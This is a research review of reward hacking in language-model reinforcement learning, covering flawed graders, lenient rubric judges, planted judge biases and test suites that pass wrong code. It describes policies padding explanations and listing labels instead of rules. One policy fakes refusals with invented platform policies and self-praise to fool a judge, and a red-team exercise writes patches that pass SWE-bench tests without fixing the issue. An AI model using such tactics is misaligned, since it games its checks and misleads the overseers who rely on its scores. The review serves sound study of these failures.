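$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and subtracts penalties for a wrong decision and for excessive length. Take a case in which three features settle the decision, and an explanation that cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its $F_1$ is about 0.55. An explanation that cites only the three would get 1.

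One of the flawed graders scored sufficiency instead, which is how far the cited features settle the decision. It gives both explanations full marks, because a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when irrelevant ones are added. Another scored recall but not precision. The outcome-only grader checked only whether the stated decision was right, not the reasons for it. Others misread features at random, treated similar features as interchangeable, or worked from a rule list with one rule missing. In the last variant, a language model (Claude Haiku) picked out the features an explanation cited, and code calculated the score from the features it found.

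Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader ranked a pair of explanations the wrong way round. They wrote explanations of known quality for 60 cases, some faithful, some padded and some plainly wrong. For a pair whose true rewards differ, let $V$ be the flawed grader's score. The selection error is

$$\Pr\big[V(\text{worse}) > V(\text{better})\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr\big[V(\text{worse}) = V(\text{better})\big]$$

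A perfect grader has a selection error of 0, and one that guesses has 0.5. Graders were also labeled optimistic if they scored answers too high on average and pessimistic if they scored them too low.

Selection error is a sensible measure for GRPO because a grader that ranks answers wrongly can reinforce the worse ones, whereas a grader that scores every answer 0.3 too low gives the same advantages as a perfect one.

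They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each grader and tested it on 96 cases from rule lists outside its training set. The starting model had a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | True reward after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
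| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| One rule missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model reads the features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy trained on the sufficiency score learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. In the first of two runs, it ended with a sufficiency score of 0.940 on the test cases, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but was about four after training on the exact grader. The explanations got slightly shorter in words, so a developer tracking answer length would have missed the padding. Recall-only scoring also led the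 policy to pad, and it ended with a recall score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

The outcome-only check failed differently. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so nearly every answer scored 1, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true reward fell to 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. This all-or-nothing grader made no mistakes in checking the decision, but the decision was the wrong thing to check, because a perfect score gave no information about the reasons.

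Random misreading also did more damage than its rate suggests. A grader that misreads each of ten features 15 percent of the time gets at least one wrong in about 80 percent of answers, since $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. A graded score made of many small checks can therefore be much noisier than any one of them. The noisy grader did not inflate scores in these runs. In the first, its training score was 0.515, while the policy's true reward on the test cases was 0.678.

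The language-model grader did no measurable harm. The run that used it ended at 0.865, close to the exact grader's average of 0.871. At the start of training it scored answers too generously, at 0.884 against a true 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit it. The selection error of 0.090, measured on the training rules, predicted the result better. But this was a single run, and the language model only listed the features an answer cited. It never judged whether the explanation was good, so a policy had little to gain from sounding convincing.

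Arunkumar and colleagues fitted their results with a simple rule. Define damage as the true reward after training with the exact grader minus the true reward after training with the flawed one. Then

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that gave any signal. The factor $u$ is there because a bad ranking can do harm only on steps that change the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ came out at 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimism did more than twice as much damage for the same selection error. Their explanation is that an optimistic grader gives the policy something undeserved to aim for, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good answers.

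The rule describes 13 runs that had already finished, and it predicts only about half of the damage from the outcome-only check. "Damage" also includes both missed improvement and actual decline. With the sufficiency score, the average damage was 0.218. About 0.14 of that was improvement that the exact grader would have produced and the flawed one didn't, and about 0.08 was a decline from the starting point.

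The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several training set-ups. In ten runs on the sufficiency score, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and exceeded two standard errors in seven. The padding appeared in every run. In their tests, the number of trained weights, the numerical precision and the length of training did not explain the smaller effect. The starting model's skill did matter. The damage was 0.087 for a better-prepared version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and 0.017 for a weaker version. Optimistic graders again did more damage per unit of selection error, but both coefficients were less than a third of their original values.

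In the replication, recall-only scoring did more damage than sufficiency scoring (0.122 against 0.083), even though it had lower selection error on the prepared explanations. Selection error is therefore useful for spotting a grader that rewards padding, but it doesn't predict how much a run will lose.

Even the exact grader's formula, $F_1$, can hide the problem. In a last test, Arunkumar and colleagues gave the trained models 80 cases from real, publicly available access rules. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything. Its recall was 0.965 and its precision was 0.702, tied for the lowest of any version, yet it had the highest $F_1$, at 0.779. $F_1$ is also a soft score, and on these rules the padding was visible only in the separate figures for precision and recall.

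### Lenient extraction and word overlap

Two smaller cases show similar effects in more ordinary training set-ups, though neither is strong evidence.

In one experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The prompt asked for the final answer between two tags, but the grader extracted answers leniently and could credit the right number anywhere in the working. Over 100 steps, the reward rose from 0.377 to 0.498, while the share of responses that used the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. Any software that relied on the tags would have stopped working, but the reward didn't show this.

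A strict grader that read only the tags would have been misleading in the other direction. The accuracy of the last number in each response, a fairly reliable measure of the model's real answer, rose from 0.258 to 0.335, so the mathematics had apparently improved while the formatting deteriorated. Even that improvement is uncertain, though. This was a single run with 50 evaluation problems, and in a final test that always took the model's most likely next token, accuracy was 46 percent both before and after training.

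The other case comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, in which Verma (2026) trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions. The main reward was an $F_1$ score for word overlap with the reference answer. This gives credit to answers that are half right, but also to wrong answers in the right form. For example, if the reference is "Paris, France", then "Lyon, France" scores 0.5.

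Verma added a reward for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. These were summed with the score for a correct answer, so the agent could earn the behavioural points without answering correctly. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, while the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

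The diagnosis is plausible, but some details don't fit it. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the accompanying table shows about one query per question at step 1,000. The early evaluations also used only about 36 questions per dataset. One later model's score on a trivia set dropped from 66.7 to 55.6 percent when it was measured on 500 questions. A fall of 6.9 points, even averaged over several datasets, could be partly due to the choice of questions.

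Removing the other four parts of the reward did not help. When Verma trained on word overlap alone, the agent ran many redundant searches, the run collapsed, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. Verma thinks the extra searches spread because nothing in the reward penalized them, and that a single reward signal stops being useful for training sooner than several different ones. The book gives no accuracy figures for this run, so these explanations are reasonable guesses about one failure.

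Verma's remedy was to make the behavioural points depend on the answer. If $f$ is the word overlap and $b$ the sum of the behavioural rewards and penalties, the new reward is

$$r = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,b, \qquad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

The behavioural points count at zero with no overlap, at about 31 percent of their value with an overlap of 0.5, and at 73 percent with a perfect match. Verma reports that, with this formula, the agent stopped sacrificing correctness for good behaviour. "Lyon, France" would still earn 0.5 plus nearly a third of the behavioural points, so the formula reduces the problem without making the score strict. It also works only if the policy gets some answers at least partly right. On questions where the overlap is almost always zero, answers earn almost no behavioural points, and the policy again learns nothing from groups in which every answer fails.

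## Judges and rubrics where no program can check the answer

In most cases so far, researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with some kind of answer key. Even Su's run with the overrated layouts had reference answers to search for. Medical advice and essays have no such key, because two good answers to the same question may hardly share a sentence. For these tasks, researchers usually compare the judge with another grader they trust more.

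### A large reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI introduced this approach for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its rankings of 90,000 pairs of answers. They then trained a policy against each small model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

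They plotted the scores against the policy's distance from its starting point. The distance is $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score starts at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains wear off. The score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to zero when $d$ reaches $e$ times $d^*$, where KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, but $\beta$ was smaller for larger ones, so a policy could train against them for longer before the true score began to fall.

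Random error in the small reward models can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if a score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score still raises the true value, though by less than it raises the score. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This fits the difference between random and systematic errors in the arithmetic experiments.

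The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

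### How a rubric becomes a number

It's hard to tell what earned an answer its score from a reward model. A rubric divides the score into criteria written for the particular question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the weights. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

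$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose someone who takes blood pressure tablets asks whether ibuprofen is a good choice for a headache. The policy answers that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, suggests paracetamol without giving a dose, and says that a sudden, severe headache needs urgent care. The table shows the points that a careful judge and a lenient judge give this answer under an invented rubric.

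| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives the maximum daily dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises urgent care for a sudden, severe headache | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the user to stop the blood pressure tablets | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

The lenient judge gives full credit for the second criterion, though the answer meets only half of it. A careful judge would fix that. But if the answer also claimed that paracetamol can't damage the liver, which is false and dangerous, the careful judge would still give it 0.7, because none of the four criteria covers that claim.

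### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and on 19,806 science prompts. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one.

A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades didn't affect training. Each model comes from a different developer, but GPT-5.4 and both training graders come from OpenAI, so the panel isn't fully independent of the training graders.

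Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical (%) | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science (%) | 75.8 | 92.1 |
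| Exploitation rate, medical (%) | 39, rising to 65 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science (%) | 63, rising to 75 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate on the medical prompts rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rise is more informative than the level. A criterion can be newly credited just because the grader marked it inconsistently, so new credits will contain an unusually large share of errors even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. On the other hand, requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion leaves out any weakness that even one of them shares with the grader.

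The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36 percent of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, as in the paracetamol example, even though the grading prompt required every part. In 35 percent the judge credited something the answer did not say, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

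Mahmoud and colleagues found the other failure when they took the rubric away. They had the panel models compare medical answers from the untrained model with those from the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

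The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. Training raised the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers also became 2.8 times as long, and longer answers are more likely both to mention what the rubric lists and to contain mistakes. The evidence is correlational, since no run varied the rubric's weights.

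The judges' prompt may have skewed the 78.4 percent figure towards the untrained model. For the comparison without a rubric, the prompt included instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers.

A stronger judge largely fixes the first failure but only reduces the second. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training against GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.95 and 0.31 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. Even the better science model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its untrained version. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

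HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, gave mixed evidence. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked there at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B rose to about 0.32 and stayed there. This supports the finding that GPT-4o-mini was too lenient. But HealthBench also rewarded the second model for answers that the panel, judging without a rubric, considered worse than the originals. About 76 percent of the benchmark's weight goes to content that should be present, so it probably has a milder form of the same gap.

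### Judges that reason before they score

Developers can also strengthen a judge by having it reason before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this at Meta with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The standard was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their stronger grader. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some of the smaller models gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning to predict its scores.

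The researchers trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the judges gave a score immediately, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also earned higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. These scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' accuracy before training did not predict which of them would produce this result. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly below the 87.8 of a 14-billion-parameter judge that the policies had exploited in the usual way.

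The experimenters then read the answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model being trained, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note saying that the refusal was correct and well explained, and a made-up policy text with a rule against exactly this request. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and found no adversarial content, and it gave the refusal a 9.

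All 100 answers the experimenters inspected used this strategy, so the high scores did not reflect quality. The prompt for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, already included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The experimenters rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy specifically, but the judge still gave high scores to answers that used it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on difficult prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This policy added extra requirements to its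 answer and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was essential. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often as one that had also imitated its reasoning (85.1 versus 85.9), but policies trained against it scored well only with their own judge. The paper presents this as evidence that detailed supervision makes better judges. A less favourable explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b also learns its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the small judge works on the large one too. The invented policies fit this explanation well, although no experiment tested it directly.

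These results also make the steady exploitation rates for GPT-OSS-120B in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs less reassuring. Their medical runs ended after about 475 steps, well before the point where the Llama policy's scores began to rise sharply. The tasks and scoring were different, so we don't know whether longer runs would have shown the same rise.

### Planting a bias to date the onset

With a real judge, it's hard to tell when hacking began or which weakness started it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias to a judge. In their test environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric and another checks only for a chosen feature. If the feature is present, the answer gets a bonus of 0.5:

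$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the biased score, and the clean score is recorded separately. The average gap between the two scores is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of answers have it.

The features were particular words, a fixed structure, a warm closing phrase and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the gap reached a threshold and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the onset step that occurred most often.

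Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It did not appear with closing phrases on VerInstruct or fixed structure on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely used them there.

| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
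| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in answers with good and bad clean scores early in training. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower, presumably because the clean part of the reward discouraged the feature. This resembles the conditional advantage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. But the pattern doesn't hold across datasets, and the ratio doesn't account for how often the policy initially wrote the feature, which Lyu and colleagues found important.

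A feature can appear late and still spread quickly, as self-praise did after more than 450 steps. Fixed structure on VerInstruct spread slowly after it appeared, and its estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 combinations of thresholds. The structure seems to have been harder for the policy to produce. When asked for each feature directly, the policy produced the structure 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time.

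CHERRL can show when the policy starts exploiting the planted bias, but not other biases. The clean score comes from Qwen3.5-27B, which has its own biases. If the policy exploits one of those, both scores rise together.

### When the reference judge has the same bias

All of these experiments use a model as the reference, so they share this limitation. Suppose that a share $h$ of the policy's answers have some feature, such as a confident tone, that adds nothing to their quality. Let $Q$ be their true average quality, and let the training judge and the reference judge overrate the feature by $b_T$ and $b_R$. Their average scores are then

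$$T = Q + b_T h, \qquad R = Q + b_R h, \qquad T - R = (b_T - b_R)h$$

If the two biases are equal, the gap is zero however common the feature becomes. If they differ somewhat, the gap opens, but the reference's average can still rise while quality falls. Suppose quality falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the feature spreads from none of the answers to all of them, with $b_T = 0.4$ and $b_R = 0.3$. The training judge's average rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the reference's from 0.6 to 0.7. A developer would conclude that half of the improvement was real, when the answers had become worse.

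*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a growing gap. This holds for a judge that always scores 0.1 too high, but not for one that prefers a certain feature, because an unchanging preference still affects scores more as the feature becomes more common. Choosing the reference judge from another family makes equal biases less likely, but the invented policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b also helped the trained model get a high score from GPT-4.1.

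Comparing the models' verdicts with those of human experts can give some idea of how large the shared errors are. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the models agreed with them using macro-F1, which averages the accuracy scores for met and unmet criteria and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

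Each panel model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. The tests used different answers and different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but close agreement between models doesn't guarantee equally close agreement with experts. Experts also disagree with one another about as much as the models disagreed with them, which limits how precise a standard based on expert judgment can be.

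Those experts labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against any of these judges. To find out whether a policy has learned to fool the panel, experts would need to rate that policy's answers from late in training, preferably without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

Human judges can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so, and they warn that their experiments can't capture this difference between what people approve and what they want. A reader who isn't a doctor can easily miss a false medical claim, but anyone would notice a refusal in place of an essay. Reading a handful of the Llama policy's answers would have been enough to find the refusals.

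Programs can check parts of an answer even when they can't judge the whole. In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues ran their VerInstruct models on IFBench, a test of instructions that code can verify. The untrained model scored 31.7. Training with the clean reward raised the score to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Its score did fall on WritingBench, another test of open-ended writing, from 4.5 to 3.9, so judges don't always miss this kind of damage.

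Failing a check is good evidence that a response has a fault, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is good. The prompt about habits asked for at least 350 words, which a program can count. The refusal passes that check with about 370 words, including an invented policy and praise for itself.

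## What strict programmatic graders miss and get wrong

Strict programmatic graders reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, and these errors aren't random. Developers often treat a strict grader's average score as the true accuracy in mathematics and programming, where code can check the whole result and not just one property, such as an essay's word count. That average is usually a better estimate than the average from a judge that the policy is training against.

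### Correct answers in the wrong form

Huang and colleagues tested three open-source math-grading programs on solutions by a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. On every dataset, at least 98 percent of the answers a program accepted were correct (its precision). Recall, the share of correct answers that the program accepted, was lower and varied a lot, as the table shows in percent.

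| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| DeepScaleR | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| ORZ-Math | 89 | 94 | 95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78 | 86 | 88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35 | 58 | 47 |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86 percent, matches the result for VERL's program on the four mathematics sets. That program mostly compares text. The other two programs interpret mathematical notation and average 92 and 93 percent recall, so using either one instead roughly halves the false negative rate. In general science, where answers take more varied forms, even the best program rejected more than two in five correct answers.

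The grader rejected two answers that were equivalent to the reference answers but written differently. One problem was to count the points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was the binomial coefficient "$n$ choose 4", and the model wrote $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In the other, the reference was $\pi/4$ and the model answered 45°.

Rule-based graders reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve. The Hugging Face program accepted 92 percent of correct answers from two reasoning models, noticeably less than from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve, because the rules often misjudge the answers to those problems.

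When a strict grader's recall is as low as 47 percent, a policy could double its average score just by learning the expected notation. The average can also stay flat while the policy improves. Suppose accuracy in mathematics rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the grader rejects the answers to all the newly solved problems. Recall drops from 95 to 86 percent and the average stays at about 0.47, so a developer might stop a run that was still improving.

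Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because their policies learned to avoid them. But the rule they planted was the same for every problem. When a grader rejects 45° because the reference answer is $\pi/4$, the policy can't learn to avoid the error, since the reference may use radians in one problem and degrees in the next, and the policy never sees it.

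This may be why having a small language model recheck the rejected answers helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where it added 2.3 points to the benchmark average. The recheck increased training time by 25.7 percent, but the program-only run did not catch up when given more compute. That run finished just 1.8 points above an older model trained on easier problems and a tenth as much data. In general science, training with the program alone gave 41.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and adding general-verifier as the second reader gave 45.0. The difference is about seven questions out of 198, in single runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. A recheck also gives the policy a judge to exploit, as happened with the brace.

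Tests for software have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. The tests were written for one particular fix, so they may require a detail that the issue never mentions, such as the name of a new function.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from this benchmark and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests are more likely to turn up in hard tasks, so the rate probably doesn't apply to the rest. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, would be faulty. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a more recent benchmark,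 were broken.

Training data has the same fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training. When either model flagged a test that might reject a correct patch, both wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the official fix in the detail in question. The audit counts a task as faulty only if its tests reject such a patch. It found 1,091 faulty tasks out of 2,265, or 48 percent, and both model families confirmed 963 of them.

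The models designed their patches to fail a particular test, so the 48 percent figure doesn't measure how often the tests reject correct patches, and most correct patches might pass. But when a test depends on an unstated detail, a policy can pass it only by guessing or by having seen the official fix, so the strict score partly measures luck and memory. The auditors tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, but only 184 of 588 attempts met their conditions, which included passing the audit again.

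### Wrong answers that pass every test

Tests can also miss bugs. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version called MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang used the two to measure how training on tests that miss bugs affects a model, and registered the main analysis in advance. Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in five runs with rewards from the original tests, and in five otherwise identical runs with rewards from the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on new problems.

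The leak inflated the training reward but barely affected accuracy on new problems. After 400 steps, the 95 percent upper bound on the gap between the two groups was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set as acceptable. But training improved the models by only about 2 points on the new problems, so the leak could still have erased about a third of the gain.

About 15 percent of the rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so GRPO gave all of its positive advantage to those programs.

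Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of those programs under written rules and confirmed that 47.6 percent were wrong (95 percent interval, 36 to 61 percent). Many of the others had failed because an extra test rejected correct code or used an input that the problem didn't allow, or because the program hit a time limit. The share was 68.8 percent under an earlier version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang recognized more of these exceptions. Even with over 30 times as many tests, the larger suite was a poor guide to which of the rewarded programs had real bugs.

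Zhang's evidence suggests that the models didn't learn these bugs in training. Untrained models already produced the characteristic wrong output on most of the problems with persistent false positives. The false positives also clustered on problems that a check requiring little compute could identify beforehand. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems with programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the flagged problems, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

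The bugs also had little in common. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A policy can learn one trick that works everywhere more easily than it can learn mistakes that vary from one problem to the next, which may explain why the false positives didn't increase during training.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a case like this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and identifies the ones that travel east, and the model has to give a rule that explains why, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual grader checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes, though it contains no rule.

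Another grader renames the trains and cars, leaves their properties unchanged, and tests the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with the same settings, one against the usual grader and one against the renaming grader. In the first run, the scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. The usual grader's score then kept rising while the renaming grader's levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

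Both graders are fixed code. The usual one was right about which trains go east, but its reward curve was misleading because it checked the labels instead of the rule. The renaming grader closes only one loophole. An answer could still pass by listing each eastbound train by its full description instead of its name.

Helff and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in released models, giving each one 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano used it 368 times, GPT-5 mini 83 times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 four times. Models that they believe had no training with verifiable rewards never used it. They conclude that training with verifiable rewards produces the shortcut, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models that did have such training never used it. Olmo-3.1, which trained for longer, used it 13 times. The two controlled runs are better evidence, although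 there was only one with each grader.

### How often a wrong patch can pass

Rajan tested whether SWE-bench Verified accepts bad patches. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests a fix has to pass and the start of the official fix, and had it write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on extra inputs, and counted a task as hackable only if the results differed.

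| Attacker | Tasks with any difference (%) | Tasks with a difference on a case stated in the issue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the official fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The figures for the same 49 tasks range from 8 to 58 percent, depending on the attacker and the definition of "wrong," so a claim that some share of the benchmark "accepts wrong patches" means little unless it states both. The second column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the official fix on an obscure input and still be a good solution. The attacker in the last row is most like a policy in training, which doesn't see the official fix, but that attacker did see the tests. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

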